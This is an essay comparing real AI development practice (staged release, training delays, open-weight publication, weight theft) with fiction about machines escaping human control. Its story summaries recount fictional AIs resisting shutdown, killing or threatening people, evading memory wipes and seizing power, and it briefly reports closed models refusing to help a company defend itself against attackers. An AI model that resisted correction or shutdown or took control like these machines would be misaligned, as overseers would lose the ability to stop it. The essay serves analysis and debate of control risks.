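Companies develop and release commercial AI models in stages, so no single moment matches Brewster's order. A company first trains a model, starting with a long stage called pretraining, and tests it. It may let a few customers or researchers try the model before selling access to everyone, and it can withdraw the model later. Someone can stop the process at any of these stages, and in November 2026 one company did so at two of them.

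Anthropic's decision to delay training its next AI model would not make a dramatic film scene. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the company, which makes the Claude models, announced the delay in an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the company moved pretraining from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. It wanted time to tighten security and improve alignment, meaning how well the model's behaviour matches what people intend. Amodei said that no particular incident prompted the decision, and that the delay would grow if the company wasn't satisfied by January. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models, the most capable kind, until it gets better at spotting misuse.

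The essay also suggests that the starting act may happen without a general release. Amodei worries about recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build the next generation of AI. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Claude already writes more than 80 percent of the code Anthropic adds to its systems, though Amodei believes no current model could produce its own successor unaided. Anthropic now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on more capable ones, and Amodei wants Congress to impose a wait of 60 to 90 days. He compares the pause to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. A company could take the step he fears inside its own offices, with no launch and no customers. Of the four stories, *Age of Ultron* comes closest to this, because Ultron wakes in a laboratory before anyone has decided to use him.

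A decision can take months and still be made by very few people. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, and that the company alone decides when its security and alignment are good enough. Anthropic also released two new models on 9 November, three weeks before the essay. The commentary does mention, though, that Anthropic held back an earlier model, Mythos, from February to June, and Amodei has written that this probably lost the company much of its lead. Real deployment is therefore far slower than in fiction, but the number of people who can say no may be almost as small.

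Amodei's proposals for legislation would add some. He wants government agencies, or organisations they license, to test models, and he wants outside evaluators to work within AI companies with nearly the access of an employee. Such evaluators could have objected to Stark's experiment before the party. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, replies that the plan only moves the problem. According to Freedom Bunker's summary, he complains that Amodei says much about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who would hold a kill switch over it. Le Pogam calls the result "Skynet with a press office". The comparison is loose, since nobody could switch Skynet off, but it is fair to ask who would control the switch.

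A more basic disagreement is over whether careful stages are enough. Amodei holds that the right choices can make the risks very small. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi accepts that bad choices would make the risks worse, but objects that Amodei asserts more than argues that good choices can make them very small. If Zvi is right, a company could run every stage well and still finish with a machine that nobody can stop, as in the films, but without the single act that causes it there.

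### Publishing a model's weights

Publishing an AI model's weights is one real act that resembles the fictional switch. The weights are the billions of numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them and enough hardware can run the model. Anthropic keeps its weights on servers it controls and sells access, so it can change or withdraw a model. Other companies publish theirs for download, and these models are called "open-weight". The publisher can later delete its own copy, but everyone who has downloaded the weights still has them.

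AI Central, in *What “Open-Weight AI” Means*, presents this permanence as a benefit to customers. When Anthropic retired two Claude models, every application built on them had to move to another model or break, while organisations running downloaded models did not face this problem. But the same permanence means that no supplier can take a downloaded model away from a criminal. Users can also adapt one to a new purpose within hours on a single powerful processor. Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle* adds that whoever runs the model becomes responsible for security and software updates, so the publisher cannot repair every copy if someone discovers a dangerous flaw.

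How much this matters depends on how capable the published models are. In December 2026, Sebastian Raschka, a research engineer who works on language models, measured the gap between open-weight and closed models. He compared the date each open-weight model's weights came out with the date a publicly available closed model first scored at least as well on a fixed index of tests. A Japanese summary, HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*, gives his results.

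| Open-weight model | Days behind closed models at release |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 71 |
| Kimi K3 | 95 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 130 |
| Amazon Ergo | 175 |

On 3 December the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, and the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. A closed model had reached 337 about 93 days earlier. In September the software non-profit Mozilla, using a different measure, put the gap at about 4.4 months, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind frontier US*.

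The results of publishing a model's weights are easier to predict than those of the act in "Answer". By the time the weights come out, the public has usually had a closed model of similar ability for two to six months, and has some idea of what it can do. The largest models are also hard to run. Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's set-up for it lists 64 or more specialised processors, so most people who might download it couldn't run it. Plenty of governments and companies can afford that many processors, though, and the file will still be in circulation when the hardware is cheaper.

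Publishing a model's weights is a single act, but a company can take a long time to do it. @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に 「最高性能のオープンモデルはほぼ中国発」の理由* describes an analysis by the research firm RedMonk, which found that the wait between announcing a model and publishing its weights has generally grown. Meta published the weights of Llama 2 on the day it announced the model, but waited 96 days to publish those of Llama 3.1. RedMonk also found that the reasons for waiting have shifted from safety reviews towards commercial judgement. People inside the company therefore have weeks or months to object, although they now seem more likely to succeed if they raise concerns about revenue than about danger.

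Keeping weights private isn't always safer. Anthropic argues that open-weight models lack safeguards against misuse in areas such as cyberattacks. Yet @IT also recounts that when attackers broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, the closed models it asked for help refused because of their safeguards, so it defended itself with an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI.

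Weights can also be stolen. If a thief copied a closed model's weights and posted them online, the effect would be the same as if the developer had released them, and nobody could reverse it. Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic told investors in October 2026 that it was delaying its next model to improve its protection against such theft. A theft of this kind is the nearest real equivalent to Lightman's telephone call, except that the thief would probably know what he was taking.

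Even so, a company that publishes its model's weights gives up exclusive control on purpose, whereas Brewster and Stark expect to stay in charge of the machine and find out that they are not. After publication, anyone able to run the model can control it, so there is no single controller left to stop or persuade.

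## Why the person cannot take the act back

A company that publishes its model's weights knows that it cannot recall them. Charles Forbin, the scientist in D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966), knows the same about his machine, and he tells the president so two days before he is due to switch it on. Dwar Ev in "Answer" assumes that whoever can start a machine can also stop it, but a bolt of lightning stops him within seconds. Other writers describe the loss of control at greater length, which makes it easier to follow. Two of the fullest accounts in English are *Colossus*, which became a film in 1970, and Jack Williamson's story "With Folded Hands" (1947).

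### *Colossus*: a lock with no key

Colossus is a computer inside the Rocky Mountains that takes over America's nuclear weapons. The president wants it because he is tired of the job. In the novel's opening chapter, which BingeBooks reproduces, he says that Colossus will relieve him of the responsibility for millions of lives that every president since Roosevelt has carried. Forbin, uneasy, reminds him of an insecticide that killed the insects that ate the red mite, so that the mites overran the Midwest. The president answers that people beat the mites. Forbin agrees but says they did it by withdrawing the insecticide, and this time "there is no way of walking back". He says the whole point of Colossus is that nobody will be able to stop it.

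Forbin shuts everyone out of Colossus, including himself, because if an American could switch it off, so could a spy or a president who lost his nerve, and the deterrent would be weaker. Kirkus Reviews quotes the boast that "no human being can touch" Colossus once it is running. Forbin's team even leaves the final inspection to Colossus, because researchers have found that it can check itself better than they can. It spends three days and nights examining its own workings and then declares itself fit.

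In the film's long opening sequence, which has no dialogue, Forbin walks alone through the machine, turning it on, and seals it. An essay on a University of Southern California website, also called *Colossus*, says he finishes by flipping a switch marked "Danger Radiation" on a remote control. From then on, anyone who goes inside to turn the computer off will die.

Colossus soon reports that the Soviet Union has secretly built a similar system, called Guardian. The two machines want a communication line between them, and their governments agree. The machines begin with simple sums, work up through calculus, and end in a language that only they understand. The leaders become frightened and cut the line. Both machines demand it back, and when the leaders refuse, each fires a missile at the other's country. The leaders hurriedly restore the line. Colossus then shoots down the missile heading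 for Texas, but the other missile destroys a Soviet oil complex.

After that, people resist only in secret. Forbin meets Guardian's designer, Kuprin, in Rome. The machines find out, decide they no longer need him, and have Soviet agents kill him. They keep Forbin alive because Colossus needs a man who understands it and can deal with other people on its behalf. In the novel, the president had been planning to give Forbin a medal and a university to run once Forbin was no longer useful. Colossus watches Forbin through cameras and sets his daily timetable. To get time unobserved, Forbin claims that his colleague Cleo Markham is his mistress. He and Colossus bargain over how many nights a week he needs her and settle on four. She uses the visits to carry messages between him and his team.

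Forbin's colleagues try to overload the computer, and Colossus has two of them shot. Technicians then start disabling the missiles under cover of routine maintenance. According to TCM's *The Forbin Project*, Colossus responds by blowing up missile sites in both countries. In a worldwide broadcast, it calls itself the voice of world control and tells people to obey it or die. RetroZap's *Colossus* recounts that it also promises to solve famine, overpopulation and disease, and predicts that people will come to love it. The film ends with Forbin answering, "Never!"

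### "With Folded Hands": a rule nobody can change

In Williamson's story, as printed in Astounding Science Fiction (1947), Underhill sells clumsy household androids in a town called Two Rivers. One afternoon he walks past a new showroom, run by a rival firm that turns out to have no human staff. Its slim black machines, called humanoids, are unfailingly polite and offer every household a free trial with no payment down. In return for permanent service, customers sign over their property. A single brain, the Central, controls all the humanoids from a distant planet called Wing IV. They follow one rule, the Prime Directive: "To serve and obey, and guard men from harm."

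Most of the town gives in without a struggle. One of Underhill's salesmen resigns because his new humanoid says he no longer has to work. The bank calls in Underhill's loans. When the humanoids take him to court, the judges and lawyers already have humanoid assistants. At home the humanoids take away his wife's needles because they are sharp, her novels because the characters are unhappy, and his son's football. His daughter gives up the violin because she will never play as well as the humanoids.

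In the second half of "With Folded Hands", the family's lodger, an ill old man named Sledge, admits that he invented the humanoids. Weapons based on his discovery had destroyed most of the life on Wing IV, and a few politicians and adventurers still wanted fighting machines to loot other planets. Sledge fled from them and built machines that nobody could turn to war or crime. He designed the Central to defend the Prime Directive against all human meddling. He also added an exemption for himself, which forbids the humanoids to touch him, interfere with him or enter his home unless he asks.

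Sledge worked happily at the Central for years, until a stranger broke in and tried to shoot him. The humanoids operated on the man's brain, and he woke up smiling, with no idea why he had come. Sledge then toured the planet to find out what the man had hated, and found people with nothing to do. The humanoids had banned most sports and all science as dangerous, and had put every means of suicide out of reach. Sledge went back to change the Directive, but the humanoids overpowered him despite his exemption and exiled him. They explained that he was as dangerous as any other man now that he wanted to change it.

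Sledge's last hope is a weapon small enough to fit on a kitchen table, which he and Underhill build to destroy Wing IV from 109 light-years away. While Sledge aims it, Underhill watches some humanoids working on a roof across the alley and waits for them to stop, but they go on building. A humanoid then breaks the lock, comes in and turns two knobs. The humanoids have known about the weapon all along and have shielded the Central against it. They let Sledge finish because the same process will give them unlimited power to serve people on every world.

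When Sledge collapses, the humanoid does nothing because of his exemption, so he gives the exemption up to get its help. In hospital the machines report that they have removed a brain tumour that made him imagine he was their inventor, but they have really removed his memory. Underhill rides home beside a humanoid driver, telling it that he is perfectly happy and that it won't have to operate on him.

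Larry McCaffery's *An Interview with Jack Williamson* (1991) records where Williamson thought the story came from. He wrote it just after the Second World War, when the atomic bomb had made people wonder what other well-meant inventions might do, and his notes described the theme as a perfect machine that proves perfectly destructive. Much later he also saw his early childhood in it. His family lived on a remote Mexican ranch, and his mother, who feared scorpions and mountain lions, kept him in a crib for too long. He could not hate the people who confined him, because he loved them, and the story feels closer to that experience than to fear of the bomb.

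### How control passes to the machine

In both works, the maker loses control in the same four steps, starting with a safeguard against enemies that also shuts out the maker. Forbin and Sledge both have real enemies, so neither is foolish to want one. Their safeguards refuse everybody, so the machine doesn't have to decide who is a friend. Sledge at least sees that he might need special treatment, but he asks for the wrong kind, an exemption that protects him from the humanoids without giving him authority over them.

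The machine then starts to treat interference as a threat to its task. Colossus responds to a cut cable much as it would to an attack, and the humanoids see a proposal to amend their rule as a danger to the people it protects. Neither needs to hate anyone to do this, and the humanoid that wrecks Sledge's weapon speaks without malice or anger. The maker's expertise now puts him in danger, because the person who knows the machine best is the most likely to find a way to stop it. Kuprin dies for this, and Forbin and Sledge lose their freedom.

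The machine also needs something to threaten people with or to offer them. Colossus can threaten people from its first day, because the American government has given it the job of controlling the nuclear missiles. The humanoids offer their services, which works more slowly but has a greater effect, because people who accept the help stop learning to manage without it. By the time Underhill's wife wants the machines gone, they are driving the trucks, staffing the bank and helping the police.

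Finally, people accept the machine's terms. Williamson and the film-makers both handle this step well, because each concession is sensible at the time. Restoring the line saves a target in Texas. A bankrupt salesman may as well sign, since those who sign get better service. But every concession leaves people less able to refuse the next demand, and it spreads the responsibility. One man designed each machine, but in Two Rivers thousands of people sign away the chance to undo Sledge's act, and he is not present for any of the signings.

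### Disobedience and bad orders

These stories mix the fear that the machine will disobey with the fear that it will obey a badly chosen order.

Critics disagree about whether the computer in *Colossus* develops its own goals or carries out the one it was given. SF Encyclopedia's *Colossus, the Forbin Project* describes a computer that "develops ambitions of its own" and ignores all commands. A review in Strange Horizons argues instead that the machine has to control human beings because its purpose is peace and they start the wars. The film podcast The Next Reel's *Colossus* agrees, and finds the machine frightening because it does not malfunction. The dialogue mostly supports this second reading. Colossus announces that its builders wanted to prevent war and that it has done so, which is true. But it also orders Forbin to build still larger computers, and it is hard to say whether peace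 requires them or Colossus simply wants them. Viewers can therefore find support in the film for whichever fear they already have.

"With Folded Hands" is a purer case of the bad order. The humanoids ignore what Sledge tells them to do, but they never abandon the purpose he gave them. Troynovant's *Perfect Servants* compares the Prime Directive with Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics and finds that they make the same basic points. Asimov's laws forbid a robot to injure a human being or let one come to harm, and require it to obey orders unless doing so would break that rule. Williamson's directive mentions obedience before protection, but the humanoids give protection priority. Sledge also never tells them which harms are too small to prevent. When Underhill bitterly suggests a set of wooden blocks for the new games room, a humanoid warns him that they are hard and might splinter, and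 offers plastic ones.

William Stoddard, in *Robots, liberty and the tyranny of "benevolence"*, an appreciation for the Libertarian Futurist Society, treats Williamson's story as part of a conversation among science fiction writers. Asimov's robot stories often turn on how the laws apply in an awkward case. Williamson supposes that the machines apply their rule without difficulty, and asks whether anybody would want the result. Asimov described a similar situation in "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), where machines quietly steer the world's economy for humanity's good and have made themselves indispensable. His heroine, the robot psychologist Susan Calvin, thinks this may be wonderful. Being unable to go back is a disaster only if the new situation is bad, and Asimov and Williamson disagree about whether it is.

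The two fears call for opposite precautions. Someone who expects a machine to disobey will want to fix its purpose permanently, while someone who expects to choose the wrong purpose will want to be able to change it later. Sledge fixed his machines' purpose so firmly that he could not change it. This also makes his story hard to classify, because the machines take over and depose him, as in an uprising, but do so by following his instructions.

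### Two machines that people do stop

In Stanley Kubrick's *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), the computer HAL 9000 runs a spaceship on its way to Jupiter. HAL predicts that a part in the ship's antenna will fail. The two astronauts who are awake, Dave Bowman and Frank Poole, find nothing wrong with the part, and mission control reports that, according to an identical HAL on Earth, the one on board has made a mistake. The men shut themselves in a pod, where they believe HAL can't hear them, but it reads their lips through the window as they discuss disconnecting its higher functions and leaving on the automatic systems that keep the ship going.

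HAL kills Poole and three hibernating colleagues, and refuses to let Bowman back in from his pod. Bowman blasts himself through an emergency airlock without a helmet. He goes to the room that holds HAL's memory and slides out its modules one at a time, while HAL pleads with him, says that it is afraid, and finally sings "Daisy Bell", slower and slower. The ship carries on without HAL, but the disconnection is not permanent. In the sequel, *2010* (1984), HAL's designer switches it on again and concludes that it broke down because its orders required it both to report accurately and to conceal the purpose of the voyage. HAL's disobedience may therefore be another result of a badly chosen order.

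Unplugging WOPR in *WarGames* would launch the missiles, so its designer, Stephen Falken, and the teenager who started the trouble have it play noughts and crosses against itself instead. It then plays out every plan for nuclear war in the same way, gives up on all of them and suggests a game of chess.

| Work | Can anyone reach the machine? | What it can threaten or offer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
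| *Colossus* | No; radiation surrounds it | Nuclear missiles; an end to war, famine and disease | Colossus rules |
| "With Folded Hands" | No; patrol ships guard its planet | Safety, housework and medical care | The humanoids rule |
| *2001* | Yes, for a man willing to risk the airlock | The crew's lives | Bowman disconnects HAL |
| *WarGames* | Yes, but shutting it down starts a war | Nuclear missiles, though it never bargains with them | WOPR stops by itself |

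HAL talks more fluently than Colossus and can read lips, so intelligence does not explain why HAL loses and Colossus wins. HAL loses partly because its memory was designed to be serviced in a room that people can enter, whereas Forbin made sure that nobody could get into Colossus that way. HAL also wastes its bargaining power. It could have threatened the other crew members while they were alive, but it kills them all, so when Bowman gets back on board he has only himself to protect. Colossus bargains better and always keeps plenty of hostages.

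In *WarGames*, by contrast, WOPR keeps its power to the end and loses only its reason for using it. Its builders never fixed what it was allowed to conclude from a game, so two people can still change its mind by giving it the right example. Sledge had made such a change impossible in the Central.

Stopping the machine is hard in both films. Four of HAL's five crew members are dead before the survivor shuts it down, and WOPR stops with moments to spare. Each plot also requires the machine to be stopped. Kubrick's film is about something much larger than a faulty computer, so HAL has to be gone before the ship reaches Jupiter, and a thriller for teenagers could hardly end in nuclear war.

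### What the plot takes for granted

The off switch that fails is a convention in English-language science fiction. In the *Star Trek* episode "The Ultimate Computer" (1968), a crewman who tries to disconnect a computer called M-5 dies in a beam of energy, and Captain Kirk has to talk the machine into shutting itself down. In *Terminator 2: Judgment Day* (1991), Skynet starts its war because its frightened operators try to shut it down. The convention exists because a working switch, used promptly, would end most of these stories early. The story of the sorcerer's apprentice likewise depends on his forgetting the word that stops the broom.

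To make the failure convincing, a writer usually has to arrange several other things, and the four works above show what they are.

For the act to be irreversible, there has to be only one machine that matters. *Colossus* has two, built by enemies, but they join forces almost at once. The *Colossus* essay describes the American computer destroying its Soviet partner, while RetroZap describes it announcing that the two are now one. Either way, one machine ends up giving the orders. If the machines had stayed rivals, each government might have used its own to check on the other's. A check like this helps the astronauts in *2001*, who become suspicious of HAL when its twin on Earth disagrees with it.

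Nobody can go back to an earlier version, either. Forbin has no older, less capable Colossus that could take over the missiles for a while. Two Rivers does have something similar in Underhill's androids, which are clumsy but obedient. Williamson rules them out in the first few pages, when a humanoid kindly tells Underhill that his industry is always the first to collapse.

Partial measures come too late or not at all. In the opening chapter of *Colossus*, the president and Forbin discuss whether and when to switch the machine on, but neither suggests giving it a tenth of the missiles for a year to see how it behaves. Forbin's colleagues eventually try to take the weapons away a few at a time, but by then Colossus is watching. Bowman and Poole are again the exception, since they plan from the start to turn off only the part of HAL that worries them. The *Colossus* essay objects that viewers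 have to accept two governments irrevocably giving up their missiles, and argues that the film's warning is too obvious and implausible to have much force. The premise is strained, but Jones gives the president a believable motive for not asking questions, because he badly wants to put the burden down.

Once these conditions are in place, an author may find it hard to let people defeat the machine. Jones did bring Colossus down in a sequel, *The Fall of Colossus* (1974), but only with help from Mars. When Williamson expanded his story into a novel, *The Humanoids*, his editor, John W. Campbell, suggested that people might defeat the machines with psychic powers. Williamson told McCaffery that he was half convinced nothing could destroy a perfect machine, and he meant the humanoids to learn the powers too and use them to brainwash everybody. The ending he published was so ambiguous that, by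 his account, no two of about fifty newspaper reviewers read it the same way.

The last assumption is that the choice comes at a single moment. Colossus takes over at eight o'clock in the morning, on a written order, with none of the stages that real companies go through. "With Folded Hands" is more realistic on this point. Sledge spent three years building the first section of the Central by hand, then stayed on as a useful adviser while the humanoids spread. When Underhill asks why he didn't stop them while he could, Sledge says he was enjoying the work and had fallen in love with his own creations. He doesn't blame a physical barrier such as a fused switch or a wall of radiation.

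## When the AI stays under one person's control: owners and guardians

Forbin and Sledge both build machines that stop obeying them, but the machine in an owner story will obey anyone who has the right glasses or password. The danger can end as soon as a different person gives the orders, so the writer doesn't need a sealed mountain or a wall of radiation. For the same reason, many owner stories end as guardian stories, with a better person controlling the same machine.

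### Four owners

In *Spider-Man: Far From Home* (2019), an armed AI passes from a good owner to a bad one in a few seconds. Tony Stark, who designed Ultron, has died and left a pair of glasses to Peter Parker, the sixteen-year-old who is secretly Spider-Man. The glasses connect him to EDITH, an AI that can read the phones of everyone nearby and command armed drones from orbit. The first time Peter uses it, he almost kills a classmate. He wants to delete an embarrassing photograph from the boy's phone, but EDITH mistakes the boy for a target and sends a drone after the school bus.

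Peter decides he isn't fit for the job and looks for somebody who is. He chooses Quentin Beck, who seems to be a hero from another version of Earth and has just helped him fight a giant made of fire. In a bar in Prague, Peter tells EDITH to transfer control to Beck, and confirms the order when EDITH asks. After he leaves, the bar dissolves, because it was a projection, and so was the giant. Beck is a bitter former employee of Stark's. With EDITH's drones he can fake a much larger attack on London and pretend to defeat it.

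EDITH asks Peter to confirm that he wants to hand over control, but nobody vets Beck. Peter means well, because he doubts that a teenager should own such a weapon, but the only remedy he can think of is to find a suitable adult. Stark should have known better than to leave a private arsenal to a schoolboy. In *Captain America: Civil War* (2016), he supports an agreement among 117 countries to put the Avengers under a United Nations panel, partly because of what Ultron did. Peter eventually takes the glasses back and calls off the drones, but a doctored recording convinces the public that he ordered the attack. The lie is easy to believe because he could have ordered it without anyone's approval.

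In Daniel Suarez's novel *Daemon* (2006), software carries out its owner's orders after he dies. When Matthew Sobol, a wealthy computer game designer, dies of brain cancer, a program he has hidden across the internet detects the news reports and activates. It kills two programmers from his company, recruits helpers through his games and forces businesses to serve it. In computing, a daemon is a program that runs in the background until an event triggers it. Sobol's does little reasoning of its own. It monitors the news and carries out whatever he planned for each case.

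Sobol's position is more secure than any living owner's, because nobody can arrest him, bribe him or change his mind. His program kills people on his instructions, though the plot looks like an uprising because no human touches a keyboard. In Suarez's sequel, *Freedom™* (2010), the network that grows out of the software offers its members a fairer way to live. Readers who like the result may see Sobol as a guardian, though he never asked for anyone's consent.

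In the third season of *Westworld* (2020), the owner of a powerful AI turns out to be under its control. Engerraund Serac and his brother have built Rehoboam, a computer that predicts the course of every person's life and quietly steers people towards the lives it predicts. Serac survived the nuclear destruction of Paris as a boy, and he believes that people left to themselves will wipe themselves out. He locks away anyone whose behaviour upsets the predictions, including his brother. The last episode reveals that Rehoboam has been telling him what to say through an earpiece, and that he has been obeying it. Rehoboam did not have to seize control, because Serac had decided that it knew better. Command then passes to Caleb Nichols, a former soldier who does building work, and he orders Rehoboam to erase itself. People are free of such control only until the next season, in which a robot has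 brought most of humanity under its control by other means.

In Jesse Armstrong's film *Mountainhead* (2025), the owners could undo the damage whenever they liked. Ven, the richest of four friends in the technology business, has released a tool for making convincing fake videos on his social network. The friends spend a weekend at a mountain mansion while the videos set off riots and killings around the world. In *The Tech Titans Are Villains Now. Is It Unfair?*, Perry describes how they bring the habits of investors to everything. After engineering a coup in Argentina, they consider one in the United States, and they test and revise a murder plan as a start-up would its first product.

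The intended victim is Jeff, whose company has an AI that can tell real videos from fake ones. Ven needs it, but Jeff won't hand it over, and the disorder is making Jeff richer. The others trap him in a sauna and threaten to burn him alive until he agrees to a deal. By the next morning he and Ven are discussing business again. Unlike Forbin, who cannot shut down the machine in *Colossus*, the two men in *Mountainhead* effectively have the means to stop the harm, but they haggle over it while people die.

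Perry says the typical technology billionaire in popular culture has changed over two decades from Tony Stark to someone closer to Lex Luthor, Superman's rich enemy. This describes the industry's reputation better than it describes film history, since Fredersen was a villain in 1927 and Tyrell's company was selling artificial people in 1982. Perry makes a stronger political point when he argues that AI systems have become too important to remain "private kingdoms" subject to the moods of a few men. Neither he nor Armstrong says who should govern them instead.

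### The key to the Entity

*Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning* (2023), which Joe Biden watched while he was president, and its sequel *The Final Reckoning* (2025) tell one guardian story. It begins on the *Sevastopol*, a new Russian submarine. American intelligence has infected the submarine with an experimental cyberweapon, an AI later known as the Entity. The Entity tricks the crew into believing they are under attack. They fire a torpedo, which comes back and sinks the submarine, and the Entity escapes onto the internet.

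The Entity's original source code remains on the seabed, in a locked chamber that opens with a cross-shaped key in two halves. Anyone who reaches the code may be able to destroy the Entity or command it. The world's governments want to command it. Ethan Hunt, an agent of the Impossible Missions Force, a secret American agency whose existence the government denies, decides to destroy it and stops taking orders. In the first film, he doesn't think anyone should control it. The Taipei Times (2023) explained why Hunt differs from the governments by saying that his team knows what would happen if such a weapon fell into the wrong hands, but this doesn't quite describe his position, because it implies that some hands would be right.

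The blogger Zvi found the governments believable. In *Mission Impossible: Dead Reckoning Part 1 AI Takeaways*, he criticised the common assumption that humanity would unite against an AI that wanted everyone dead. In the film, the officials who learn of the threat keep competing to control the AI, and nobody proposes that countries work together to kill it. Zvi also noticed that Hunt makes a political argument, that no one should have this kind of power, although he could have made the simpler point that trying to control the Entity will fail and get everybody killed.

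Denlinger, the American director of national intelligence, shows how badly such an attempt can go. He tells Gabriel, the Entity's human agent, that he is the only official who knows where the chamber is, and proposes a partnership. Gabriel kills him. Being the only person who can stop a machine is dangerous, because the machine can protect itself by removing that one person.

Zvi thought the key was nonsense, because an early copy of the code shouldn't give anyone control over an AI that has been rewriting itself ever since. One reader objected that an AI that rewrites itself to serve its goals would presumably pass those goals on, so a condition for shutting down might survive from the first version. Another replied that this isn't guaranteed, because a self-improving machine might examine its old goals and keep only some of them. The plot works only if the first reader is right, but neither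 film explains why that would be so.

A thief named Grace steals half of the key. On a train, she nearly sells the complete key to Eugene Kittridge, the director of the CIA, for 100 million dollars, but changes her mind. Gabriel takes the key from her, and Hunt picks Gabriel's pocket during a fight on the train's roof. The first film ends with Hunt flying away from the wreck.

### The trap and the last scene

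Two months later the Entity has made itself known, gained a cult of followers and begun taking over the world's nuclear arsenals one by one. Luther Stickell, Hunt's dying friend and hacker, has written a "poison pill", malicious software that will work on the Entity if someone joins it to the source code. Gabriel has lost the Entity's favour and now wants to control it. He steals the pill and leaves a bomb that kills Luther. Controlling the Entity requires both the pill and the code, so Hunt and Gabriel need the same two things.

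Hunt gives himself up and asks President Erika Sloane to let him fetch the code from the submarine. According to Fandom's *Mission: Impossible – The Final Reckoning*, a page in a fan encyclopedia, her cabinet opposes the plan, but she authorises it in secret. Hunt dives to the wreck, recovers the module that holds the code, and drowns on the way up, but Grace revives him.

The trap depends on the Entity's wish to survive. It intends to start a nuclear war, but first it needs a safe place, and it has chosen an underground data vault in South Africa. The team connects a special storage drive, left behind by Luther, to the vault's computers. When Hunt joins the pill to the code, the Entity will enter the drive, believing it is the vault, and someone must then pull the drive out. GamesRadar's *Mission: Impossible – The Final Reckoning ending explained* gives the time available as 100 milliseconds,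 about half the time most people need to react to something they see. Grace gets the job because she is a pickpocket. According to the same article, Sloane's advisers believe that destroying the Entity outright would also destroy the world's networks, so the team has a practical reason to capture it.

Meanwhile, the advisers urge Sloane to strike first against every country whose missiles the Entity controls, and to destroy one American city to show other countries that the United States is sharing the loss. She refuses and orders the American missiles taken offline, but the Entity gains control of them anyway. Her decision can't save the world by itself, but it keeps millions of people alive long enough for the trap to work.

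Hunt climbs from one biplane to another and takes the pill from Gabriel, who dies trying to escape. Hunt joins the pill to the code while falling under a burning parachute, and Grace pulls out the drive in time. Kittridge collects Hunt but gets only a ruined module. Later, the team meets in Trafalgar Square, where Grace hands Hunt the drive with the Entity inside. They walk off in different directions, and Hunt disappears into the crowd.

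### Locking the machine and burning the formula

Harold Finch, in the television series *Person of Interest* (2011–2016), tries to solve Hunt's problem in advance. After the attacks of September 2001, he builds a computer called the Machine that watches everyone in the United States through cameras, phones and records. He wants it to prevent terrorism without letting the government spy on whomever it likes, so he closes the system to everyone, including himself. It gives out only the Social Security number of a person who is about to kill or be killed, and somebody has to investigate to find out which.

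Forbin also locked himself out of his computer, Colossus, but it had missiles. Finch's Machine can only give people information and relies on them to act. Finch is so afraid of what it might become that he makes it delete its memories every night. The Machine gets around this by setting up a company whose employees print out the memories and type them in again the next day, without knowing what they are typing.

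Even with the lock, the story still centers on one man. The government cares only about terrorism and ignores numbers that point to ordinary murders. Finch's business partner, Nathan Ingram, can't bear this and builds a back door to get those numbers. After the government has Ingram killed, Finch uses the back door himself and hires a former CIA officer to help the people the numbers identify. He runs this service from an abandoned library without answering to anyone, and he is right in nearly every episode.

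Finch's enemies have an AI called Samaritan, which is open to its users. When Samaritan first asks for commands, its sponsor, John Greer, replies that he would rather hear its commands for him. Jonathan Nolan, who created *Person of Interest*, later created *Westworld* with Lisa Joy, and Serac is recognisably Greer's successor. Finch finally releases a virus that should destroy both Samaritan and the Machine, even though he regards the Machine almost as a child. A copy of the Machine survives, defeats a copy of Samaritan and goes back to giving out numbers. Finch retires, leaving the Machine as the last guardian.

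In Čapek's *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*, Helena is married to Domin, who manages the island factory where all the robots are made. Women everywhere have stopped having children, apparently because robots have left people with nothing to do. Dr Gall, one of the factory's scientists, tells her that the universities have petitioned for limits on production, but the shareholders refuse and governments want more robots for their armies. He adds that nobody has the courage to demand a complete stop. Helena sends him away, asks her maid to light a fire in the middle of summer, and burns both copies of the manuscript that explains how to make a robot.

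Helena consults only the maid, Nana, who can hardly read a newspaper and thinks all inventions offend God. Helena asks Nana what she would do with the greatest invention in the world, and Nana says she would burn it.

Domin and his colleagues then come in to celebrate the end of a robot revolt that they had kept from Helena to avoid worrying her. They explain that the manuscript was their "trump card" because the robots cannot reproduce without it. Minutes later they learn that the revolt has succeeded and that robots have surrounded the house. They vote on whether to offer the manuscript in exchange for their lives. Three are in favor, and the builder Alquist leaves it to God. Helena points out that Domin hasn't asked her. He calls her "child", tells her not to worry, and goes to fetch the manuscript. Only a scrap with a few words on it remains, and Gall says he would need years of experiments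 to recover the rest.

Seton Hill University's *RUR* says Helena burned the manuscript on the theory that ending production would also end the economic and political collapse, and stresses that the men had kept her ignorant of the real threat. She didn't know what the manuscript was worth because Domin hadn't told her about the revolt, and he would have stopped her if she had told him her plan.

It is less certain that the fire dooms mankind, because the robots already have orders to kill everyone and might not have kept a bargain. The proposed sale was also ugly, since it would have saved a little over thirty people on the island and given the robots a permanent future. In a way, Helena gets what she wanted, because robot production stops. The robots kill everyone except Alquist, then learn that they will die out as well. Čapek ends the play more hopefully, with two robots who fall in love.

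Čapek also gives the accountant, Busman, an objection to this way of telling the story. Gall confesses that he secretly altered some robots to make them more human, and Helena confesses that she asked him to. Busman works out that Gall changed only about one robot in a million. He blames the sheer number of robots instead, and says that demand controls output, whatever the management thinks. If he is right, burning the manuscript is a late and largely symbolic response to a problem that millions of customers created.

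| Guardian | What the guardian does | Who else knows | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peter Parker | Gives EDITH away, then takes it back | Beck, who is lying to him | The public blames Peter for the attack |
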